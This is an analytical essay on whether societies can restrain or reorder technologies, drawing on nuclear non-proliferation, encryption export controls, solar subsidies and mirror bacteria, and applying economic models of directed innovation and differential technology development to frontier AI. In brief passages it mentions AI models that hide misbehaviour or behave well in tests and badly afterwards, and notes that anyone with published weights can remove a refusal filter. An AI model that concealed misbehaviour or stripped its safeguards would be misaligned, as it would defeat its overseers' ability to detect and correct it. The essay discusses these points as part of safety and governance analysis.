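The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire the weapons and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

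According to *Paths Untaken*, states have undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The figure includes programmes that governments only considered, so it overstates how much states gave up. But South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under American pressure.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Many states could rely on a nuclear-armed ally to defend them, which gave them much of the benefit of a bomb without having their own. States that wanted a bomb needed enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make these are large, expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors have still missed some. Iraq belonged to the treaty but ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

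The United States and the Soviet Union, which led the nuclear arms race, did not hold back. They built tens of thousands of warheads while working to keep other countries from getting any.

### Strong encryption

The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, and failed. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export it, because intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

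In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, his supporters got around the export rules, which covered software but not books, by having a publisher print the program's source code. People overseas could then scan the code and run it.

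The government also proposed the "Clipper chip", which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys with legal authorisation. A researcher found a flaw in it in 1994, few people bought it, and the government abandoned it. Meanwhile, American companies complained that foreign competitors were selling what they could not. In 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

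While they lasted, US export controls on encryption delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign users. Software companies shipped deliberately weak versions to foreign customers, and in 1995 a French student broke the encryption in Netscape's export browser in about eight days. The controls also left a security hole that affected users at home and abroad after the policy ended. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak codes in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force a connection to use them.

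### Solar power

Governments wanted more solar power than the market would supply, so they paid for it. Its success didn't require anyone to give anything up.

Solar panels were once too expensive for anything but satellites and remote equipment. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels on a large scale in 1994. In 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for twenty years to anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid, and electricity customers paid for this through their bills. This created a market, and manufacturers, increasingly in China, built large factories to serve it.

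As production grew, the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from more than $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s to less than 40 cents in 2019. The price fell by about a fifth each time the total number of panels ever made doubled, so ten doublings reduce it by almost 90%. Between 2009 and 2019, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by almost 90%, from about $360 to about $40 per megawatt-hour.

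AI Impacts describes how nuclear reactors, like most new technologies, at first became cheaper as countries built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction and small-scale experiments with new designs, so the industry learned less about building plants cheaply and safely. American safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold.

Part of the difference comes from the technologies themselves, since a factory can make millions of identical panels, whereas a reactor is a huge construction project. But governments also strongly influenced how much practice each industry got, and that practice affected the price. Economists have built formal models of how subsidies redirect innovation in this way.

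### Mirror life

The newest case is mirror bacteria, which nobody can build yet. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known organisms use the same form for a given purpose. Their proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. Researchers can already make some mirror-image molecules, and a few hoped to eventually make a whole bacterium from them.

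In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists had themselves worked towards creating them. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists asked that nobody create such an organism, or fund attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

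The scientists who asked that mirror bacteria not be made thought the first was at least ten years away. By 2026 their request had hardly been tested, because nobody could make such a bacterium yet. Most biologists also give up little by complying. Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but the request did not cover them, and chemists can make them without a living mirror cell.

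The difficult decisions are about the intermediate steps toward a mirror bacterium. Ribosomes are the machines that cells use to assemble proteins. A mirror-image ribosome would be a convenient way to manufacture mirror drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Researchers who want to hold back have to decide where to stop while each step still looks useful and fairly harmless.

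### What made restraint easier

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Size and speed of the advantage forgone | Substitutes | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Modest: scientific results at once, products years later | Other experiments, or the same ones later | A small field, mostly with one funder in the US | Fairly high, since researchers publish and know each other's work | Delay of about seven months, then regulated growth |
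| Cloning and editing babies | Small for cloning; larger for editing, but only for some families | Embryo screening, treatment after birth | Potentially many laboratories and clinics | Low until someone announces a birth | Long delay, now under pressure for editing |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, within years | An ally's protection | Dozens of states | Fairly high, with some serious misses | Lasting restraint in most states, none in nine |
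| Strong encryption | Large and immediate | Weak encryption, a poor one | Any good programmer | Low, since people can copy code instantly | Several years' delay abroad, then failure |
| Solar power | None; governments paid extra to get it | Coal, gas and other sources | Many manufacturers | Not relevant, since nothing was forbidden | Redirection |
| Mirror life | Small and distant | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Few so far | Uncertain | Restraint so far, barely tested |

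Governments have sometimes restrained technologies that offered a large advantage. Nuclear weapons and strong encryption were both very valuable, but governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons far better. A bomb needs rare material and large plants, whereas the encryption program PGP fitted on a floppy disk. Most governments could also rely on an ally for protection instead of building a bomb, while a bank with weak encryption was less secure.

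Being able to see violations matters most when a technology's advantage is large enough to make people cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge programme for years afterwards. Imperiale and Casadevall still count the treaty a success, because in fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. A ban on use can apparently last a long time even when the ban on development fails.

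Rules also work better when people are ashamed to break them. AI Impacts suggests that a company that infected volunteers with covid in defiance of regulators and medical ethics would have risked its existence, regardless of the fine. Scientists have particular influence over such norms while a field is young, but a norm that depends on a few respected people can disappear quickly. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo for years, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

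### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the size of the advantage it offers and the equipment it requires. But rivals can imitate a finished model cheaply, and published weights spread as easily as the encryption software PGP did. Controls are therefore more likely to work before a capability exists than afterwards.

It is easy to see a data centre but hard to see what it is used for. AI Impacts notes that someone who starts building a nuclear power plant in the United States will soon attract attention, whereas it may be hard to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Inspectors who want to know which capabilities a company is developing would have to look at the training itself.

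Frontier AI also lacks several conditions that made past technologies easier to hold back. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas observes that people have more readily dropped technologies that took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way. A half-finished mirror bacterium earns very little, but AI companies sell each improvement and use the revenue to pay for the next. Maas adds that restraint was also easier when a single institution controlled a technology or the public disliked it, and in 2022 he judged both conditions weak or absent in AI. The NIH could stop most American recombinant DNA research by withholding grants, but no agency has that power over AI companies, which are funded by sales and investment.

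Like Berg's letter, the July 2026 statement by AI company employees was a warning from people doing the work. But Berg and his colleagues could stop the experiments themselves, and other laboratories followed. The employees had to ask the government for help because none of them decides what their companies train.

Nuclear companies had to keep building reactors to get better at building them, whereas AI companies can keep improving models without selling them, though with less money.

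Technologies also differ in how much failure of restraint society can tolerate. Nine nuclear-armed states are far better than twenty-five, and a second nuclear power plant only roughly doubles the waste. But if a single very powerful AI system could endanger everyone, as AI Impacts considers possible, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still be inadequate. This is a serious objection to relying on restraint to prevent superintelligence. It applies much less to AI that finds software flaws, because each month that fewer attackers have the tool gives defenders time to patch.

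### Two readings of the same history

A determinist can explain all six cases by arguing that restraint lasts only until a technology becomes useful. On this view, biologists paused their research for seven months and then built an industry. Cloning had little to offer anyone, and embryo editing is attracting companies now that it works better. The great powers all built the bomb. Encryption spread despite opposition from the world's strongest government. The subsidies only brought forward a solar industry that cheap manufacturing would have created anyway, and nobody has yet been tempted to create mirror life.

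Maas, by contrast, thinks the record is imperfect but better than states' rational interests would predict, and often better than people expected at the time, as with Kennedy's forecast. If a decisive military advantage were enough to make every capable state adopt a technology, there should be far more than nine nuclear powers. A determinist can reply that the other capable states had allies to protect them, which is largely true, but those alliances also resulted from political decisions.

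The determinists have the stronger argument about whether leaders will permanently restrain themselves. None of the six cases involved a leading country or company permanently giving up a technology that it could build and that offered it a large advantage. Nuclear weapons are a precedent for leaders keeping a technology while stopping others from getting it. That precedent supports limiting the number of countries with a dangerous AI capability more than it supports expecting the United States and China to do without it.

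Subsidies may have made solar power cheap decades earlier than the market would have on its own. Panels became cheap because manufacturers made so many of them, and for years few customers would have bought them without a subsidy. The argument that solar power would have become cheap anyway leaves out this difference in timing.

A government could subsidize AI tools that repair software flaws without first persuading anyone to stop building tools that exploit them, so a subsidy would be much easier to start than a moratorium. But the subsidy wouldn't stop people from building the exploiting tools. Similarly, global coal use kept growing even as solar panels became one of the cheapest sources of electricity in history.

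## Who decides which AI capabilities are built today, and why those?

Most of the money in AI is private, and a few American companies control much of it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest forecasts from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Most of this spending goes on chips and data centres, which the companies use themselves or rent to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

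Public budgets are far smaller. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research across most of science, has about $9 billion a year, which the four companies spend in under five days. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models. The companies' capital spending reaches that amount in about an hour.

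These comparisons are rough, because a data centre may run a search engine or store photos as well as train AI. But universities and governments can't afford to build frontier models on budgets like these. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for all this from advertising, cloud computing and online shopping. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more cash than they invested. In the same months of 2026, the surplus was $1.3 billion, on investment of nearly $497 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on their accounts. They are also borrowing more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four and Oracle issued $218 billion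 of bonds in those nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

Investors therefore have more say than they used to. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 13%. A company in this position has a strong reason to prefer capabilities that customers will pay for soon over those that mostly benefit people who aren't its customers.

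### What share goes to safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which means it can move chips freely between uses.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this compute goes to safety research. In a model of a frontier company, Gan assumes that 5% goes to safety, 50% to research into new capabilities and 45% to customers. In 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to keeping superintelligence under control. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible for this work.

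Gan also asks where a company should get the compute for more safety research. Taking it from customers gives them less service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. In his model, taking it from capability research always does less harm once that research uses more than about 64% of the compute, and he thinks, based on Anthropic's accounts, that its share is higher than that. The 73% also includes safety research and other internal uses, so the comparison is only approximate.

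Safety research is a small but growing share of the papers at leading machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three of them, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers a somewhat different set of conferences and finds a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. An older and much-quoted figure of about 2% covers AI papers of all kinds from 2017 to 2022. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) attributes it to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The conference figures are higher both because safety research has grown and because they cover a narrower selection of papers.

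Even the 8.3% figure is a poor guide to spending, since one training run can cost more than hundreds of papers. It also gives little indication of which dangers researchers work on. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the longer count, 657 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 were about training models to behave as intended. Only three were about biological risks and nine about "control", or ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Much of this work may be published elsewhere or not at all. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which counts the companies' own publications, warns that such a count may have little connection with their real effort.

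### What the companies are aiming for

Developers already influence which AI capabilities are built by training models harder on some tasks than others. In recent years they have put particular effort into programming. It suits their training methods because a computer can check the results, and businesses pay for it. It also helps developers with their own work, since much of AI research consists of writing and fixing code. By early 2026, AI was generating half of the new code at Google, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

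The next step is to automate the research as a whole, including deciding which experiments to run. The companies say openly that they want this. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", and reported in September that it had risen from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

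Anthropic's index needs careful reading. Claude leads this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A company that wants investors to believe in automated research, or governments to worry about it, has an interest in a high number. Stanford HAI notes that much of the data about AI comes from organisations with a stake in its success.

It also doesn't follow that research is going 26% faster. IFP compares Anthropic's measurements, which show its Mythos models improving faster than earlier ones, with those of Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both could be right about what they measured. If experiments have to wait for chips, for example, automating the programming may save staff time without making new models arrive much sooner. IFP also reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models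 improved results on an open safety problem by 97%, against 23% for human researchers with a similar amount of time, though only two humans took part.

If automated research works, it will affect the order in which many other capabilities arrive. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up than capability research, because progress in safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour may look the same as one that has stopped misbehaving. But they think automation could bring forward useful defences, such as AI that forecasts when and how someone might attempt a biological attack. They want companies to measure the speed-up in safety and capability research separately, and governments to collect some of the figures confidentially. As of 2026, the companies were choosing to pursue automated research without knowing which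 of the two it would help more.

### Why profit favours what is already ahead

There is good evidence that incentives influence which technologies people develop, a subject economists call "directed technical change". When energy prices were stable, for example, innovation mostly made air conditioners cheaper, but after the oil shocks it made them more energy-efficient.

The best-known model comes from Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. The economy has a clean sector, such as renewable energy, and a dirty one, such as fossil fuels. Each scientist chooses a sector and tries to improve one of the machines used there. If she succeeds, she earns the profits from the better machine for one period. She therefore compares the expected profit from the two kinds of research:

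R = h × p^(1/(1−α)) × L × A

R is the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research. If it is above 1, clean research pays better. Every other letter except α is also a ratio of clean to dirty:

- h compares the chances that research succeeds.
- p compares the prices of what the two sectors produce. A higher price makes a better machine more valuable. The number α measures how much production relies on machines as opposed to labour, and it determines how strongly prices count.
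- L compares the number of workers in each sector. This is the market-size effect, because more workers need more machines.
- A compares how productive the existing technology is. New inventions improve on old ones, so the same percentage improvement is worth more in the sector that is already ahead.

The price effect helps the sector that is behind, because its output is scarcer and so more expensive. If buyers can easily switch between the two products, the other two effects help the leader and outweigh the price effect, so the leading technology attracts the research that keeps it in the lead.

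The same reasoning may partly explain which AI capabilities get built by default. Programming models are already good and have millions of users, so an improvement builds on strong existing work and sells widely. A tool for detecting engineered viruses has less to build on and few buyers, even if each would pay a lot.

### A subsidy that can stop

Suppose α is one half and buyers switch readily, using about 3% more clean energy relative to dirty when clean energy becomes 1% cheaper relative to dirty. Research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, so h is 1, and whichever sector the scientists choose improves by 10% a year. The dirty technology starts out twice as productive as the clean one, so A is 0.5.

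In this economy, clean energy costs about 1.41 times as much as dirty energy. With α at one half, the formula squares the price ratio, which gives 2. The clean sector has half as many workers, so L is 0.5. Multiplying everything gives

R = 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Clean research pays half as well as dirty research, so every scientist works on dirty technology. A year later, dirty technology is 10% better and clean research pays only about 45% as well. If nothing changes, clean technology never catches up.

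Now suppose the government pays a subsidy that multiplies the profits from clean research by 2.1. R rises from 0.5 to 1.05, and all the scientists switch to clean research. Clean technology improves by 10% a year while dirty technology stands still. After eight years, A has risen from 0.5 to 1.07. The government can then stop paying, because clean research earns 7% more than dirty research without the subsidy, and its lead will keep growing. If the government stopped one year earlier, A would be only 0.97, and the scientists would go back to dirty technology.

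Waiting makes the switch to clean technology more expensive. If the government starts four years later, dirty technology will be 2.9 times as productive as clean technology instead of twice as productive. The subsidy then has to nearly triple the profits from clean research and last twelve years instead of eight. The economy also grows more slowly during the transition, because scientists spend those years improving the less productive technology.

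### When the result fails

The temporary subsidy works only if the two products are close enough substitutes. With α at one half, the relative use of clean energy has to rise by at least 2% when clean energy gets 1% cheaper. If it rises by between 1% and 2%, the subsidy still moves all the research to the clean sector, but a richer economy also uses more dirty energy, so pollution keeps growing unless the government intervenes permanently.

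If the response is below 1%, the two products are complements, meaning that people who use more of one also want more of the other. Research is then more profitable in whichever technology is behind, so a subsidy does not change how research is eventually divided between the sectors. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that, in this case, only an end to growth would prevent disaster.

AI products probably fall into all of these categories. AI that helps an accountant and AI that replaces one are close substitutes, because an employer can use either to get the accounts done. AI that repairs software flaws is a poor substitute for AI that exploits them, because a criminal who wants to break into a bank has no use for a tool that fixes the bank's software. Subsidising repair could still leave the criminal with fewer flaws to exploit, but that benefit comes from the repairs, not from drawing researchers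 away from work on attacks.

Safety and capability may well be complements. Customers will give an AI agent more work once it is reliable, so better safety research makes a more capable agent more valuable. If this is right, companies will pay out of self-interest for the kind of safety research that customers notice. But a subsidy for more safety research would not slow capability research for long, and might even speed it up.

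The model also assumes that progress in one sector doesn't help the other. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, shows that when knowledge flows between sectors, the lagging technology can catch up more easily, so the economy is less likely to get stuck and may not need a "big push" from the government. By the same logic, an economy that has been redirected would probably be less locked into its new direction. Knowledge flows freely in AI, where one base model can support many products and developers can learn from rivals' outputs.

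A government can also subsidise the wrong thing. *Transition to Green Technology along the Supply Chain* (Aghion, Barrage and colleagues, 2025) studies the use of hydrogen to clean up heavy transport such as lorries and aircraft. It finds that without industrial policy, the economy can get stuck with far too much pollution even with a carbon price. But putting too much money into the wrong early stage of the supply chain may derail the transition.

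### Steering AI towards better jobs

In *Steering Technological Progress* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz apply similar ideas to AI and wages. An innovation can enrich a country while making many of its workers poorer. The paper examines which technologies a government should encourage if it cares about those workers but can't simply give them money.

Their answer depends on how much an innovation raises demand for people's labour, how poor those people are, and how large a part labour plays in making the goods concerned. Navigation software raised demand for labour by letting people who didn't know a city work there as drivers. Self-driving cars may lower it. The government should subsidise innovations that mostly benefit poorer people and tax those that mostly harm them.

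Korinek and Stiglitz find that when production needs both workers and machines and can't easily replace one with the other, better machines raise wages more than making workers more productive does, because workers become the scarce input. They also find that companies facing workers with bargaining power will choose technology that makes the workers easier to replace, even if it is less efficient, because the companies then keep more of the money.

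A small example shows when steering is worthwhile. Suppose technology X produces 110 units of income, of which workers get 40 and owners 70. Technology Y produces only 105, but workers get 60 and owners 45. If the government can transfer income without loss, it should choose X and move 22 units from owners to workers. Workers then have 62 and owners 48, so everyone is better off than under Y. But suppose a third of every transfer is lost. Taking 25 from owners leaves them with 45, as under Y, but workers end up with less than 57 instead of 60, so Y is now better.

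Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find in a later version of their paper that steering does more good where social safety nets work badly. They also find that steering at first becomes more useful as technology makes labour less valuable, but that beyond a certain point it is better to redistribute income directly. If a machine can do almost any job for less than a person needs to live on, preserving jobs means giving up a great deal of output to keep people in work that nobody needs. Steering would then aim more at human well-being than at wages.

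The 2021 version lists several groups that could steer AI development. Entrepreneurs could consider the effect on workers when deciding what to build, unions could bargain over it, and governments could choose which research to fund. Governments could also stop encouraging companies to replace workers. Taxes fall more heavily on labour than on anything else in the economy, so a company has a reason to replace a worker with software even when the two are equally good at the job.

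### The case for leaving it to the market

Korinek and Stiglitz's own model contains a formal argument against steering technology. In a competitive economy without unpriced harms, profit-seeking companies choose the technologies that produce the most, and no alternative could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If the government can also redistribute income at no cost, it should leave technology alone and share out the proceeds.

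A more practical argument is that planners lack the necessary knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the facts needed to run an economy are scattered among millions of people, and that prices make use of them in a way no central planner can. This seems especially true of AI. Even Anthropic did not set out to create the security skills of Mythos Preview, and a government office would have known much less about what the training would produce. When several companies make different bets and one is wrong, its investors lose money but a competitor may still succeed, whereas everyone may have to follow a planner's mistake.

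Planners also face political pressure. An industry with good lobbyists could get its products classed as "protective", and a ministry that has spent billions on a technology will be slow to admit that it doesn't work. *Directed technological change* (Susskind, 2025) lists technical, political and moral limits to directing technology.

These are good reasons not to let a government choose between AI for lawyers and AI for radiologists. Customers can judge such products, and they bear most of the harm if they choose badly. The argument is much weaker for capabilities that endanger people who never bought them. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack had no part in the sale of the AI, so the price didn't include its losses. If the harm is large enough, the company couldn't pay for it even if a court ordered it to. The dirty sector in Acemoglu and colleagues' model grows for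 the same reason, since its customers don't pay for the pollution.

Hayek's argument also applies to how a government should intervene. A government could make companies pay for expected harm, or reward anyone who reduces it, without deciding which product is best. That requires much less knowledge than planning the whole industry. But someone still has to estimate the harm, and the people best placed to do so work for the companies that would pay.

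## When does changing the order of technologies reduce risk?

A subsidy can draw researchers towards a protective technology, but whether this makes anyone safer depends on when the protection arrives relative to the danger. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg suggests that the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, in China's Warring States period, may have made the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies in order to reduce the harm from others. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, and they also developed siege defences and taught them to threatened cities.

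### Bostrom's proposal and its successors

The modern idea of differential technological development began with doubts about bans. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it required no rare materials or big factories. He also worried about microscopic robots that could copy themselves in the wild. An imperfect ban on these would not be enough, because a single release might kill everyone.

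He thought people had more influence over how fast each technology develops, and possibly over which comes first. He therefore argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For the robots, he expected a weapon to be much easier to build than a worldwide defence, which would leave a "period of vulnerability" between the two. He wanted to keep this period as short as possible.

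Bostrom also compared pairs of technologies in both orders. Superintelligence could help people develop defences against the robots much faster, whereas having the robots first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He expected people to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually in either case, so he wanted it to come first. Comparing both orders is a good method, but his conclusion holds only if the superintelligence is safe enough to rely on. How to make it safe was the main subject of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought differential technological development to a wider audience.

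Sandberg was one of five researchers who later adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking at a whole portfolio of technologies, finding cases where one reduces the risk from another, and changing their relative timing. The researchers first called this a "principle" of responsible innovation. In a revised version, they called it a "consideration" that could suggest policies but not replace broader governance. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also dropped the original name. The more modest claim is easier to defend, because a government can know that one technology protects against another without knowing whether the protection is worth its price or who should pay for it.

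### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk.

A *safety* technology modifies the risky technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to stop anyone without the right code from using the weapon. Sandberg notes that the military resented the locks, took years to install them properly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

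A *defensive* technology reduces the harm from a risky technology without modifying it. Large quantum computers could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so governments and companies are introducing new kinds that should withstand them. The new encryption has to be in place well before the computers exist, because an eavesdropper can store messages today and decrypt them later. If messages must stay secret for ten years, the new encryption has to be in use ten years before anyone has such a computer.

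A *substitute* provides the same benefit as a riskier technology, as solar power provides electricity with less risk than coal. It is most useful if it arrives before people have built their factories, laws and habits around the riskier technology.

The distinction matters for AI because the three kinds of technology depend on different people. A filter that makes a model refuse to write exploits is a safety technology, and it works only while whoever runs the model leaves it on. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filter. Repairing a flaw in a hospital's software is a defence, and it protects the hospital whichever model the attacker uses. If a capability is likely to spread, defences will therefore last longer than safety features.

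### The gap between danger and protection

A small model shows how much the order can matter. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in year 5 and the protection against it in year 9. In between, the yearly hazard of a disaster is 5%, and afterwards it is zero. If h is the yearly hazard and g is the length of the gap in years, the probability of a disaster is

risk = 1 − exp(−h × g)

If h is 0.05 and g is 4, this gives 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. The table shows how the result changes with the dates.

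| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 5 | Year 9 | 4 years | 18% |
| Protection two years sooner | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 years | 9.5% |
| Protection two years sooner, danger one year sooner | Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 years | 14% |
| Both two years sooner | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years | 18% |
| Danger two years later | Year 7 | Year 9 | 2 years | 9.5% |
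| Both two years later | Year 7 | Year 11 | 4 years | 18% |

Bringing protection forward by two years cuts the risk almost in half. If the same work also brings the danger forward by one year, about half of that benefit disappears. This could happen if safety researchers found a way to make models more reliable and developers used it to build more capable ones. If the work brings both forward equally, the risk stays the same.

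Bostrom made the same point in 2002, when he wrote that advances which help attack and defence equally are neutral for security. He made an exception for advances by responsible countries, since these increase their lead over potential enemies. The exception is hard to apply because rival governments each tend to consider themselves the responsible one.

The last row of the table shows a problem with some proposals to pace AI. If a slowdown delays the danger and the protection by the same amount, the same risk comes later. Pacing reduces the risk only if protective work continues while the dangerous work slows. A pause that began after the danger had arrived and stopped protective research for a year would widen the gap between them to five years and raise the risk to 22%.

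The model also supports an argument for going faster. If the four-year gap were all research, doubling the speed of research would cut it to two years. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* starts from a related assumption, that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe and that only some orders of discovery are dangerous. If so, there is some reason to get through the dangerous period quickly. But faster research doesn't make hospitals install updates faster, so if two of the four years were installation, the gap would only shrink to three years.

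The model's least realistic assumption is that the hazard stays constant. At first only the inventor has the technology, but a few years later hundreds of people may have it. Suppose the hazard is 1% in the first year, then 3%, 6% and 10%. The total risk over four years is still 18%, but if the protection arrives after two years, the risk is only about 4%, because the two worst years are avoided. Early protection therefore matters more when a capability spreads faster.

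### When the danger has to come first

Protection often can't be developed before the thing it protects against. A laboratory usually needs a virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to make a vaccine against it. Researchers who want to detect deception by AI models need a model that can deceive. Slowing down all research that looks dangerous may also slow down the research that would have made it safe.

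This objection is correct about many technologies, but risk can still be reduced considerably. Bostrom's aim was to have defences in place before many independent powers had the weapon, which is easier than having them before anyone did. Suppose a single careful developer keeps a dangerous capability to itself for three years, at a yearly hazard of 0.5%, while others work on the protection. The capability then spreads, and the protection arrives a year later. The total risk is about 6%, although the gap between the capability and the protection is still four years. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relied on the same reasoning when it gave software owners early access to Mythos Preview. But the lower hazard depends on the developer being as careful as it claims, and on nobody stealing the model or building another one.

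Some defenses also work against threats that nobody has encountered yet. Air filters remove viruses regardless of their genetic sequence, and a company that can repair its software quickly benefits whether a person or an AI found the flaw. People can build these defenses before a specific threat appears.

The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) also found that changing the order of technologies can be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely. For example, solar power became cheap more than a century after coal came into general use, but it can still prevent emissions.

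### Can anyone tell in advance?

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do, or notice it early, and someone to be able to change when the technology arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible.

People have sometimes badly misjudged what a technology would do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. His superiors saw no significant military value in this, so the censors let him publish, and American engineers later used his work to develop the stealth bomber.

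Sandberg thinks foresight works better when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one long before they could build it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. It also helps if a technology improves gradually, since people can then extrapolate from its early versions, or if it spreads slowly enough for them to see the harm and respond, as they did with cars.

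Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are indirect and mixed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage. Artificial intelligence as a whole fits this description. The next frontier model will be both protective and dangerous, so classifying it as one or the other would not be useful.

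It is easy to see that criminals will want AI that writes working exploits, and that vaccine developers will want AI that predicts how a virus will mutate. Predicting which capabilities a training run will produce is harder, as Mythos Preview showed. A list of good and bad technologies made beforehand would soon be out of date, so developers have to test models during training and be willing to change their plans.

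Sandberg also observes that people often agree about what makes a technology safer even when they disagree about whether it is good. He cites earlier work that found technological fixes succeed most often when they act directly on the cause of a problem, when people can easily tell whether they worked, and when they improve something that already exists. New encryption does well on all three. Research on making a very capable AI share human goals does worse, because a model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and researchers disagree about what would count as success.

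### Speeding up and slowing down

Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technologies forward by a decade or more. But they are poor models for speeding up protective technology, because rivalry between great powers motivated both, and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

A neglected field may need much less money to make progress. The first studies often teach researchers a lot, while later ones have to be larger and more expensive to find anything new. If ten people work on detecting engineered viruses, another ten may make a big difference, but they would hardly matter in a field of ten thousand. Sandberg considers it a good sign if a protective technology is unglamorous, because others have probably overlooked it.

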